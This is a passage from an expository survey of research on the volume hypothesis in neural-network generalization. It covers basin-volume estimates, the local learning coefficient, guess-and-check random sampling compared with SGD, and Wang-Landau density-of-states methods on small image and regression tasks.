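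To account for long directions, the method uses importance sampling, which samples more often where most of the volume is likely to be and then corrects for the uneven sampling. It finds likely flat directions using Adam, a widely used variant of SGD that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, called its second moment. A weight with small gradients usually lies in a flat direction. The method draws a random direction, stretches it along such weights, shrinks it along the steep ones, and measures the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. For ordinary volume, the correction divides rⁿ by the nth power of the stretched direction's length. In the ellipsoid above, if the ten long axes were stretched ten times as much as the rest, every measurement would give exactly 10¹⁰ unit balls.

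Nobody knows the true volume for a real network, but if two choices of directions give very different estimates for the same network, the larger estimate is almost certainly the more accurate one. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true volume of the star domain, so the probability that it exceeds k times the true volume is at most 1/k, since otherwise the average would be too high. The chance of overshooting by 100 orders of magnitude is therefore at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while ordinary samples fall short by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude.

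That reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons between different networks. Each estimate is in effect a lower bound, so the network with the lower estimate could still have the larger volume. Comparing a good network with a bad one also requires assuming that the method underestimates both volumes by about the same amount, or at least that the two errors differ by less than the measured gap.

### Digits, photographs and text

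The smallest test used a network with 4,810 weights that classifies handwritten digits. Scherlis and Belrose measured 3,000 directions, stretching them in several ways. Even for a network this small, the combined estimate was extremely close to the largest single sample. Stretching the directions using either Adam's second moments or the diagonal of the Hessian, which gives the curvature for each weight separately, raised the estimate well above the uncorrected one.

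The full Hessian hardly helped, which is odd because it would be the ideal guide if the region were an ellipsoid centered on the network. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the directions in which the divergence rises most slowly at first may differ slightly from those in which one can travel furthest, but they can't say why looking at each weight separately works so much better. Until this is explained, it is hard to guess how much volume even the best version misses, and they say it is unclear how far their estimates are from the true value.

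The second test, on generalization, compared two copies of a 3.4-million-weight version of the image classifier ConvNeXt Atto, one trained normally on CIFAR-10 and the other with the poisoned loss. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, whether or not the estimate used Adam's second moments. This extends the earlier result to a larger and more modern network and to a measure that avoids infinite volumes. A single unusually long direction determined almost all of the uncorrected estimate for the clean network, which shows how fragile the old method is.

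For much of the training, however, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. This lasted until about step 30,000, when its losses on the validation set and the poison set began to differ strongly. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poison at first held the network back. The network did worse on all the data and had learned less, so there was less to specify. Later it fitted both the training images and the wrong answers, and its volume fell below that of the clean network.

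The reversal shows that local volume partly tracks how much a network has learned. For about the first 30,000 steps, the worse network had more volume around it. This doesn't contradict the volume hypothesis, which compares networks that already fit the training data.

The last test used Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. The chance that random starting weights would behave like the trained model, to within 0.01 nats on 20 passages of text, came out at about

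1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸),

or one in a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. That is nearly twelve zeros for each weight. The true chance could be much higher, since the method tends to underestimate. The figure also refers to this particular model, and a random draw could produce an equally good language model that makes different predictions.

Pythia's local volume fell quickly at the start of training and then more slowly, along a roughly exponential curve, as expected if it measures learned complexity. The uncorrected estimates fell in parallel, so the trend is more trustworthy than the absolute size of the estimates. EleutherAI, where both researchers worked, has since found that local volume is not competitive with other methods for detecting misaligned models. Citing this and earlier negative results on inductive biases, it has no plans to pursue local volume.

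### How fast the volume shrinks

A related approach avoids the question of absolute size. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, look at how the volume near a minimum changes as the cutoff gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby region in which the loss is less than ε above its value at the minimum. As ε goes to zero, and leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor,

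V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It equals d/2 if the loss curves upward like a bowl in all d directions, and it is smaller if the loss stays flat for longer in some of them.

Their examples have two weights. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving ε halves the area. For w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, λ is 1/4, and halving ε shrinks the area by only about 16 percent. The second minimum is simpler in the sense that reaching a lower loss takes less extra precision.

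Lau and colleagues prove that the exponent λ stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of coordinates, including a rescaling of the weights, although the constant c can change. The invariance of λ answers the objection of Dinh and colleagues, but two basins can have the same λ while one is 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times larger at every cutoff that matters in practice. Estimating how likely a random draw is to land in a basin therefore requires c as well.

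Lau and colleagues estimate λ by starting at the trained network and taking many small gradient steps, with added noise and a pull back toward the start. They then measure how much the loss rises on average. This random walk can follow curved valleys that straight lines would leave. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower estimated λ and better test accuracy, although most of the networks had almost zero training loss.

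When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for Pythia, the volume changed as it would in an ordinary bowl, with an exponent of about n/2, but studies of the local learning coefficient in language models have found something different. Scherlis and Belrose suspect their own estimator, because with few samples it mostly misses very long directions, and the short ones may well be bowl-shaped. If they are right, even the corrected estimates miss much of what makes these regions large.

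### More correct data and smaller basins

Poisoned networks have small basins, but so do some of the best networks. Fan and colleagues showed this by training networks on different amounts of correctly labeled data, from a tiny part of a dataset to all of it, and then measuring every basin using only the loss on the tiny part. All of these networks fit that part, so they are different solutions to the same small training problem.

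On MNIST, a network trained on the smallest training set, of 60 images, classified 67.5 percent of the test images correctly, and one trained on the largest, of 60,000, classified 97.7 percent correctly. Yet measured by the loss on the 60 images, the second network's basin was much smaller. The same was true on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the average and shortest distances to the basin's edge were also smaller, so a few long directions don't explain the difference in volume.

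Some networks that fit the 60 pictures generalize extremely well, but training on those pictures doesn't find them. Fan and colleagues see this as support for the volume hypothesis, since training finds the larger basin. But it is also evidence against the idea that larger basins always generalize better, because here the larger basin contains the worse solution.

More data changes which solutions are available. The crude network that fits 60 pictures gets many of the others wrong, so when those are added to the training set, its loss rises above the cutoff and its basin disappears. The better network's basin shrinks but remains.

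On the image datasets, when networks were trained and measured on the same D examples, the longest distance to the basin's edge was roughly proportional to D^α with a negative α, so it shrank as D grew. This held from 0.1 percent of the data to all of it.

| Dataset and network | α | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.184 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
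| MNIST, convolutional | −0.085 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.339 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.234 | 23.0% | 75.5% |

With α = −0.184, increasing the number of examples a thousandfold reduces the distance to about 28 percent of its original value. A fully connected MNIST network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units has about 235,000 weights, so its basin volume shrinks by roughly 130,000 orders of magnitude. That is more than ten times the 10,000-order gap that Huang and colleagues found between good and bad solutions on SVHN, even though every label here is correct. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the networks and datasets differ, but a huge gap in volume clearly doesn't indicate bad labels.

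On both datasets, the convolutional network generalized better and its basins shrank less as the dataset grew. Fan and colleagues suggest that because the network's design suits images, its loss on a small dataset already somewhat resembles its loss on all possible images, so additional examples change the loss less. The exponent α has no deeper meaning yet, and its value depends on the cutoff. For the fully connected MNIST network, lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changed α from −0.184 to −0.265.

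### Where training did not find the largest basin

The pattern did not always hold on two other tasks, the swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do on a clock. With small training sets, the network that training found still had the largest measured basin. With larger sets, networks trained on even more data sometimes had larger basins, but training did not find them.

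These differences in basin volume were small. On both tasks, the volumes varied about as much between random starts as between amounts of data, and on the swiss roll the choice of cutoff could change which basin looked larger. Fan and colleagues suggest that training might still favor the kind of solution with the most total volume, if that kind has many small basins. They did not count the basins, and without a count, one could give the same explanation for almost any case in which training finds a small basin.

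Modular arithmetic also provided a clear case of a basin shrinking while generalization improved. Networks trained on such tasks often show grocking: they fit the training data early but begin to get new examples right only much later. Fan and colleagues trained on about a third of the possible examples and extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs. The training loss hardly changed, but the basin shrank steadily, starting while test accuracy was still flat, and test accuracy eventually rose sharply.

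They consider this compatible with the volume hypothesis because training reached the large basin first. The hypothesis explains that order, but not why training then moved to a smaller basin with almost the same loss. Random sampling from the low-loss region would favor the opposite move. Something other than volume must have caused the move, perhaps a bias toward the simple cyclic solution that earlier studies of grokking found.

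Flatness can still be a sign of good generalization. When Fan and colleagues kept the MNIST training set fixed and used smaller batches, they got larger basins and better test accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the highest loss in a small neighborhood instead of the loss at a single point, also gave larger basins and modestly better accuracy. Larger basins tend to go with better generalization when networks differ in training method, but with worse generalization when they differ in the amount of correct data.

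A reasonable explanation is that basin volume partly reflects how many constraints a network satisfies. A network trained on 60,000 pictures has to get many difficult cases right. This requires precise weights, which may be easier to disturb, even when the network is tested on only 60 easy pictures. The wrong answers that a poisoned network has to learn are extra constraints too, so its basin would be smaller partly because it has more to learn, whether or not the extra answers are wrong.

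### From one basin to the probability of a kind of solution

Even a perfect measurement of one basin's volume would not include the volume of any other basin. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, gives a different point in parameter space that computes the same function. A layer of 256 units can be ordered in about 10⁵⁰⁷ ways, so nearly every network has a vast number of exact copies. Good and bad networks of the same design have about equally many copies, so the copies largely cancel out when the two kinds are compared. The comparison also depends on how many different functions of each kind there are, and star-domain measurements contain no information about that number.

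Nor would the total volumes be enough to predict what training does. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences. Let A and B be two sets of networks that both fit the training data, for example those that generalize well and those that don't. Then

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [f(A)/f(B)].

P is the probability that training ends in a given set, and μ₀ is the set's volume under the distribution of starting weights. The factor f = P/μ₀ shows how much more or less often training ends in the set than a random draw would. Before training, f is 1 for both sets, A and B. If training chose only according to volume, f(A) and f(B) would remain equal. Scherlis and Belrose consider the weaker claim that the volume term is still the larger of the two terms at the end of training.

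Local volume is relevant only to the first term, and only for one network at a time. If A has 10¹⁰⁰ times the volume of B, but training multiplies B's share by a factor 10¹⁰¹ times larger than A's, training would end in B ten times as often as in A. To measure the effects of volume and training together, Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the volume of the starting weights from which training leads to a given behavior. This volume would almost exactly equal the probability that SGD produces the behavior, but they leave the experiment to future work.

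## Guess-and-check: drawing random networks until one fits

Guess-and-check measures the total volume of each kind of solution, which the basin estimates leave out. But it produces an enormous number of failed draws, so it is practical only for very small training sets.

### The procedure and its cost

A researcher chooses a range for the weights, such as −1 to 1, then draws every weight at random from that range and runs the network on the training examples. If the network gets any label wrong, the researcher discards it and draws all the weights again. Each draw is independent, so the networks that pass are a random sample of all the networks in the range that fit the data. Their average test accuracy estimates the average over the whole fitting volume (the part of the range in which networks fit the data), and the fraction of draws that pass estimates the size of that volume.

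If a random network matched each label only by chance, finding one that fits n examples would take 2ⁿ draws on average with two classes and 10ⁿ with ten.

| Training examples | Average draws, two classes | Average draws, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 10¹⁶ |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 10²⁴ |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 10³² |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10¹²⁸ |

Real networks fall both above and below these figures. Peleg and Hein (2024) point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that random networks often give the same answer to every input, which makes them less likely than coin tosses to fit a small training set that contains both classes. For example, if nine in ten random networks gave the same label to any two images, only one in 20 would correctly label a pair made up of one 0 and one 7, compared with one in four for coin tosses.

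With more examples, real networks can do much better than chance. Pictures of the same digit resemble each other, so a network that already labels several of them correctly will probably get the next one right too. The number of draws needed for one more example equals the number needed so far, divided by the fraction of fitting networks that also get the new example right. Averaged over possible new examples, this fraction is the test accuracy of the fitting networks. Coin tosses are right half the time, so each example doubles the number of draws. At an accuracy of 83 percent, each example adds about a fifth, and going from 16 examples to 32 would multiply the number of draws by roughly 20 instead of 65,536. This is presumably how Peleg and Hein could repeat some of their tests with 128 examples of 0s and 7s, which are easy to tell apart.

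The computation required still grows exponentially unless the accuracy approaches 100 percent, and it grows faster on harder tasks. Pakman and colleagues consider it infeasible to extend the method to many classes or large training sets. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove theorems about networks drawn this way, but they too say the procedure is infeasible to run in their general setting. The experiments therefore use two classes and, with few exceptions, at most 32 training examples.

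### Agreement at matched loss

Chiang, Ni and colleagues used guess-and-check to test whether networks need gradient-based training to generalize (*Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, ICLR 2023). They reported that guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

In slides about the paper, Chiang and colleagues describe tasks with two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training examples. The network was a LeNet, a small convolutional design from the 1990s, with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They note that this network can fit the training set perfectly while getting 10,000 test examples wrong. The slides for their conference talk, *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023), also show much smaller networks, with 2 to 20 hidden units, trained with a poisoned loss to fit 11 examples and fail on five others. Guess-and-check has no mechanism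 for avoiding such networks, so if they rarely turn up, they must fill little of the volume of weight space that fits the training set.

On both datasets, the random networks did much better on new images than linear models and about as well as networks trained with SGD. However, the comparison with SGD was between networks with similar training loss. A network that already labels every training example correctly can lower its loss by enlarging its weights, without changing any answer, so Chiang and colleagues divided each layer's weights by their overall size before computing the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss and compared SGD with guess-and-check within each bin. Among networks with 100 percent training accuracy, those with lower normalized loss did better on new images.

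The result depends on matching the networks by normalized loss. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that without the bins SGD "would perform much much better", because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have high loss. So the claim is that a random network generalizes about as well as an SGD network with the same normalized loss, not that a typical random network generalizes as well as a typical SGD network.

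Comparing only networks with equal loss is a serious limitation if the question is why SGD generalizes. If SGD generalizes well because it continues to low-loss solutions, while most of the parameter volume that fits the training data has high loss, then that tendency would be part of SGD's inductive bias, and the matched comparison would hide it. The comparison can show that SGD has no large additional advantage at a given loss, but not that volume alone would lead to the same solutions.

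Chiang and colleagues also found that wider random networks did better within a bin. They took this as evidence that widening a network increases the share of good solutions among those that fit. If so, volume could also explain why large networks often generalize better than small ones, even though they have more bad solutions too.

### Pattern search and random greedy search

Guess-and-check is too slow for larger training sets and more classes, so Chiang and colleagues used two other methods that don't need gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best solution so far. Both produced networks that generalized about as well as those trained with SGD.

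Neither method samples the fitting volume, because where the search ends depends on where it starts and what lies along the way. For example, a network with a single weight between 0 and 100 might fit the data when the weight is between 10 and 11 or between 90 and 94. A random draw that fits is four times as likely to come from the second interval as from the first, but a search that starts at 0 and moves up in small steps will always stop in the first.

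Chiang and colleagues accept this limitation and say that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Their results suggest that gradients are not essential for generalization, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found using two gradient-free methods on CIFAR-10. But a local search could share whatever bias SGD gets from starting at a particular point and improving step by step, so only the tests with at most 32 examples bear directly on volume.

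### SGD with standard starting weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check experiments and concluded that SGD had done unusually badly in the original comparison because of its starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from the distribution they used for guess-and-check, with each weight between −1 and 1, which is much wider than the distributions people normally use to start training.

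Large starting weights can stop SGD almost as soon as it has fitted the data. For two classes, let m be the network's output for the correct class minus its output for the wrong one. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). The slope is about 0.27 when m = 1 but about two billionths when m = 20, which leaves SGD almost no gradient for improving the network further.

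The LeNet has five layers, so multiplying all its weights by 5 multiplies its outputs by 5⁵, or 3,125, if we ignore the constants that each layer adds. Going from a range of ±0.2 to ±1 therefore turns a margin of m = 0.01 into one of about 31. A network with the larger weights can have almost no loss even when the training images are only just on the right side of the boundary.

The same change hardly affects guess-and-check, because the method depends only on which output is larger. It therefore also largely avoids the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues raised for single basins. Stretching the range from which one layer's weights are drawn changes the units of those weights but not the proportions of good and bad classifiers.

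In the main test, Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNets with each method for each distribution of starting weights. All the networks fitted the same 16 MNIST images, eight 0s and eight 7s. The SGD runs made 60 passes through the images in batches of two, with a fixed learning rate and none of the usual aids to generalization. Peleg and Hein then tested every network on 2,008 new images.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
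|---|---|
| Guess-and-check, weights between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, properly scaled starting weights | 96.3% |

With the original range, SGD and guess-and-check do perform almost equally well. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method of scaling the starting weights, SGD improves by nearly 13 points and guess-and-check stays about the same. Peleg and Hein found similar patterns with 4 and 32 training images, with the harder digits 3 and 5, and with two pairs of classes from CIFAR-10.

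These figures are averages over all the networks, without matching by loss. They don't quite agree with the slides' remark that SGD would do much better without the loss bins, since Peleg and Hein found hardly any difference with the same starting range. The two groups may have trained SGD at different rates or for different lengths of time. SGD still has a clear advantage in the unmatched comparison when it starts from ordinary weights.

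Peleg and Hein also tested networks partway through SGD training, after a single pass through the data from a Kaiming initialization. These networks had roughly the same distribution of normalized losses as the random ones, but they did better on new images, both overall and within individual loss bins. This is the most direct evidence against the original matched comparison, because the losses are similar and SGD did not start from a bad initialization.

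Another test used 500 random networks that already fitted the 16 training images as starting points for SGD. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5 to 95 percent, and almost every network improved. Because the networks already had zero training error, the improvement came from moving within or between regions that fit the data. SGD did no better or worse from these networks than from an ordinary random start. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, plain SGD did much worse when it started from a network that had memorized random labels.

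### Why the choice of normalization affects the width result

Peleg and Hein also object to how Chiang and colleagues normalized the loss. They accept the method for networks of the same design but not for comparing networks of different widths.

Let g(x) be the output for one class minus the output for the other, so the boundary between the classes is where g = 0. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input, where L is called the Lipschitz constant, then an image x is at least |g(x)|/L from the boundary. Dividing by L turns the raw output into a measure of how far an image is from being misclassified, and enlarging the weights does not change this measure.

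Chiang and colleagues divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms instead. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The product is easy to compute, but it can be much larger than L. For example, a layer that passes on m numbers unchanged doesn't stretch its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its Frobenius norm is √m. With 64 numbers, the norm is eight times too large. Multiplying the norms compounds these overestimates across layers.

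A wide network can therefore have a higher normalized loss than a narrow one even when the training images are equally far from both networks' decision boundaries. To fall in the same bin, the wide network may need a larger true margin. This could make wider random networks look better within a bin even if width did not improve random networks in general.

Peleg and Hein instead estimated L from the steepest slope of g at any of the training or test images. With this normalization, the result reversed, and wider random networks did worse within a given bin. This estimate is also inexact, because g could be steeper at other inputs. Since two plausible normalizations led to opposite results, they based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which doesn't depend on the normalization.

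They thus attribute the apparent benefit of width in random networks to normalization, and the close match between SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. They found the same gap between the two methods when they used the original normalization. Pakman and colleagues mention both explanations together in a footnote, which can give the impression that the whole disagreement depends on how the loss is normalized.

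Comparing networks at equal loss can still be defended, because good solutions might dominate the part of the fitting volume where the normalized loss is as low as SGD makes it, even if they don't dominate the whole volume. Peleg and Hein could not test this directly, because the losses of fully trained SGD networks and random networks differed so much that hardly any could be matched. Random sampling would have to find networks with much larger margins, which are too rare to collect in useful numbers. The comparison after one pass through the data counts against this defense at higher losses but does not test the low-loss region.

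### More width and more depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. They used a LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. For each method and training-set size, they collected 100 fitting networks. They repeated this with four sets of training images and averaged the results. The training sets had up to 32 images for MNIST and up to 24 for CIFAR-10.

The MNIST LeNets ranged from 269 weights to 43,746. Even the smallest could fit any labels on the training sets in these experiments. As the networks became wider, SGD's test accuracy clearly improved, while the accuracy of random networks stayed about the same. The only exception was random LeNets on CIFAR-10, which improved slightly up to a third of the full width. The probability that a random network fitted the training data also hardly changed with width.

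For these tasks, good solutions didn't take up a larger share of the fitting volume in wider networks, but SGD still found better ones, with larger margins around the images. Peleg and Hein take this as clear evidence of a bias in SGD, since random networks with the same designs and training images gained almost nothing from the extra width. The result also limits how far volume can explain the benefits of large networks. But even without SGD, wider networks didn't do worse, which contradicts the simple argument that more weights mean more ways to fail and therefore more failures.

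When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images instead of a few dozen, it still fitted all of them and generalized well. Good settings of its weights therefore exist, but SGD doesn't find them with a small training set. Fan and colleagues' MNIST results show the same pattern in far larger networks. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different training method could find such settings, which would make wide networks less necessary.

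Adding layers, by contrast, made random networks do worse. For the LeNets, Peleg and Hein started with five layers at a third of the full width and repeatedly removed the largest layer, which on MNIST took the network from 4,753 weights to 198. On the harder tasks, SGD also did worse with more layers, but with the LeNet on 0s and 7s it stayed about level, apparently because SGD's own bias made up for the extra depth.

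Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data, and those that did fit had smaller margins. Both findings suggest that deeper networks more often produce complicated functions. The number of weights alone can't be the cause, because widening the networks added many more weights without making the random ones worse. Peleg and Hein conclude that the harm comes from the network's design, since it appears in random networks as well as trained ones. They also found the same width and depth trends with 128 images of 0s and 7s.

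They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks are known to do very well with enough data. They suspect the same is true of random ones, but checking this by sampling would take too much compute. In a simpler model called matrix factorization, Alexander and colleagues prove that depth improves guess-and-check, so the result on small image tasks probably doesn't extend to every kind of network.

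### How much of SGD's generalization random sampling recovers

At these sizes, random sampling achieves much, but not all, of SGD's generalization. In the test with 16 images of 0s and 7s, where chance accuracy is 50 percent, guess-and-check reached 82.8 percent and properly initialized SGD reached 96.3 percent. The random networks therefore achieved about 70 percent of SGD's improvement over chance, but made more than four times as many mistakes.

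The comparison with guessing matters for counting arguments because weighting all functions equally also predicts 50 percent. Random networks do far better without SGD, so weighting functions by volume already favors correct answers. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to a simplicity bias in the network's design. It reports that Chiang and colleagues' results hold with squared error in place of the usual loss, but disappear when an architecture it calls an "unbiased learner" replaces the ordinary network.

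The remaining gap shows that SGD doesn't simply pick at random from all the networks that fit, but it doesn't refute every version of the volume hypothesis. The basin version that Scherlis and Belrose discuss doesn't specify where in a basin training ends. A random network with zero training error might sit on the slope of a large, good basin, and SGD might improve it by moving further down. The experiment that started SGD from random fitting networks is compatible with this, since nobody measured whether the networks left their starting basins.

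The gap may also be largest for very small training sets. Pakman and colleagues used a different method to study sets of up to 600 images, and they propose that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. Peleg and Hein's tests with 128 images don't settle this because they used only one easy pair of digits.

Later papers describe the evidence inconsistently. Fan and colleagues write that experiments on small versions of MNIST have confirmed that randomly chosen networks behave similarly to those found by gradient descent. They cite two works, and the numbering of their references suggests that one is Peleg and Hein's. If so, the citation is misleading, because Peleg and Hein reproduce the agreement but argue that poor starting weights caused it. They conclude that functions that generalize as well as SGD's "occupy a small volume" among the networks that fit. Pakman and colleagues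 correctly cite the paper as evidence against the volume hypothesis.

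## Estimating the volume of good and bad solutions with methods from physics

Guess-and-check discards every network that fails to fit the training data, which is practically all of them when there are more than a few dozen examples. Physicists have the same problem when they try to count the arrangements of atoms that have a very rare energy. They solve it with a random walk that keeps moving away from the kinds of states it has already visited often. Researchers have used such walks on neural networks with up to 2,500 training examples.

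### The density of states

In physics, the density of states g(E) is the number of arrangements of a system that have energy E. Pakman and colleagues replace the energy with two accuracies, so that g(A, Q) is the volume of parameter space in which networks have training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If each weight can take only a few values, g is the number of such networks. Physicists call the logarithm of g the entropy.

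Suppose that, among networks that get every training example right, 10⁵⁰ score 60 percent on the test set, 10⁵³ score 70 percent and 10⁴⁹ score 80 percent. A random draw from these networks would then score 70 percent about 999 times in 1,000, even though 10⁴⁹ networks score higher. One can test the volume hypothesis by finding the most common test accuracy among such networks and comparing it with the test accuracy that training reaches.

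This approach goes back to Elizabeth Gardner's work on simple networks in 1988. *Generalisation and the Risk–Entropy Curve* (2022) applies it to deep networks, using random walks to estimate the logarithm of the distribution of error rates.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Sampling networks at random cannot measure the rare values of g. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single-layer network with 100 weights, each either +1 or −1. Visiting all of its roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible settings, at one per nanosecond, would take more than 10¹³ years. The smallest network that Pakman and colleagues studied has 75,958 such weights, and therefore about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ settings.

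Wang and Landau published their algorithm in 2001. For a network with weights of ±1, it works as follows:

1. Start from any network. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set a factor f to e (about 2.718), and start an empty histogram of visits.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the accuracies A′ and Q′ of the new network.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates. Otherwise stay at the old one.
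4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current network's pair by f, and add one visit to that pair in the histogram.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the histogram is nearly flat, for example until every pair has at least 80 percent of the average number of visits. Then clear the histogram, replace f with its square root, and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

The rule in step 3 favors pairs with low estimates. If the current pair has an estimate of 1,000 and the new one has 10, the walk always moves, but it makes the reverse move only once in a hundred tries. If the estimates of g were exact, the walk would visit each network in proportion to 1/g. Since a pair contains g networks, its visits would be proportional to g × 1/g = 1, so all pairs would be visited equally. A flat histogram therefore indicates that the estimates are right, up to a common factor. Lowering f makes later corrections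 smaller and the estimates more precise.

The walk reaches rare networks partly because each step starts from the current network. Guess-and-check discards a network that gets 299 of 300 examples right and draws every weight again, whereas the walk changes a few weights and may get the last example right. The growing estimates also push the walk out of common regions quickly. With f = e, a pair visited only 691 more times than another has an estimate 10³⁰⁰ times larger.

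Pattern search and random greedy search also keep their progress, but their final networks depend on where they start. The Wang-Landau walk continues after it finds a network that fits, leaving and re-entering the fitting region until the visits even out. If it runs for long enough, its starting point no longer matters.

The estimates give only ratios, because multiplying them all by the same number changes nothing in step 3. Mele and colleagues recover the absolute numbers by covering the full range of training errors and requiring the estimates to add up to the number of possible networks. But they measured only training error, so their counts don't separate good solutions from bad ones.

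### Two spirals

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the algorithm to a problem with 40 training points, 20 black and 20 red, along two arms of a spiral in a plane. The network has to predict a point's color from its position. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. Each weight was between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the number of units per layer, because ordinary training works best with weights of about this size.

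Zhang grouped the networks by training loss and calculated each group's average test accuracy, weighted by volume. He calls this the equilibrium accuracy. It is the expected score of a network drawn at random from all those with that loss. He then trained 100 networks of each kind with Adam, a variant of SGD, on all 40 points at once. The trained networks scored 71 to 78 percent on new points, while the equilibrium accuracy at the same training loss was 83 to 87 percent. In all eight comparisons, random networks scored 9 to 12 percentage points higher on average.

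Zhang concludes that badly overfitted networks exist but have too little volume to be a likely result of training. The measured volumes support the claim that a random draw is unlikely to produce such a network. But they also show that training does not produce networks in proportion to their volume, because it reliably ended at networks worse than the typical one.

The comparison also somewhat favored the random networks. Zhang used a single learning rate and no small batches, so better training might have closed some of the gap. The limit on the weights may matter too, because networks whose weights grew past it during training could reach the same loss with narrower margins. Chiang and colleagues tried to solve this problem by normalizing the loss.

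### House prices, digits and polymers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Ge Zhang, extended the method to larger networks and real data in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the final version in April 2026. Changing one weight at a time is too slow for thousands of weights, so they changed all of them together, as a molecular simulation moves all its atoms. This requires quantities that change smoothly with the weights, so they replaced test accuracy with a smoothed version that differed from it by less than 1.5 percentage points for most of the run.

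They also used a stronger baseline than the spiral study. For each network, they tuned the learning rate and batch size of SGD, trained between 40 and 200 copies, and compared these copies with random networks at the same training loss.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Random networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much higher accuracy |
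| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Clearly lower test loss |
| MNIST, ten digits | 250 | 362 | About 76% against 68% at a training loss of 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, deer or frog | 2,500 | 43,604 | Clearly higher accuracy |
| Electronic properties of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | Slightly lower or equal test loss |

In the polymer test, only the last part of a pretrained language model varied. At a given low training loss, the solutions that fill most of the space usually generalize better than those SGD finds. Yang and colleagues call this pattern a "high-entropy advantage."

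An ordinary simulation, in which the weights moved in response to the gradient of the training loss and random noise, provided a check on the MNIST result. Test accuracy rose slowly toward 76 percent. It also rose across moments when the training loss was between 0.04 and 0.041, so the improvement didn't come just from a better fit to the training data. This supports the Wang-Landau estimate, because the simulation didn't use an estimate of the density of states.

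The random networks' advantage depended on network width. On a version of the spiral problem with continuous labels and 250 training points, Yang and colleagues varied the width of two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000 units. They compared the random networks with networks trained by Adam, because SGD did much worse. The random networks' lead shrank as the width grew and disappeared at 1,000 units, when the network had just over a million weights. On house prices the lead almost disappeared at 100 units, and on the polymers the two methods were equal at 50 and 100 units.

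If SGD chose networks by volume, trained and random networks would do equally well. The result at 1,000 units fits this prediction of the volume hypothesis, but the results for narrow networks do not. In Peleg and Hein's tests, SGD also improved relative to random sampling as the networks widened, although it was already ahead in narrow networks, where Yang and colleagues found it behind.

The same research group explains grokking, or delayed generalization, in terms of entropy. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass instead of settling into its most probable state. On this account, gradient methods first trap the network in a region that generalizes badly, and the network later drifts toward solutions that generalize well, which occupy a larger volume. This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, who saw basins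 shrink during grokking, but the two can both be true if the good solutions occupy many small basins whose total volume is larger than that of the bad ones.

### Binary networks trained on 30, 300 and 600 images

Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of training data explained why Peleg and Hein had found an advantage for SGD while Yang and colleagues had usually found the opposite. They tested this with Wang-Landau walks on training sets of intermediate size.

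Every weight in their networks was +1 or −1. The number of possible networks is therefore finite, and g is a literal count of parameter settings, a possibility Carlsmith mentions in his footnote. This also avoids the problem of rescaled weights, since no weight can grow or shrink.

The base network had a convolutional layer with six filters, a hidden layer of 64 units, and an output for each of ten classes. A deeper version with a second convolutional layer had 76,282 weights, and a wider version with 128 hidden units had 151,862. The data came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images, divided equally among the ten classes.

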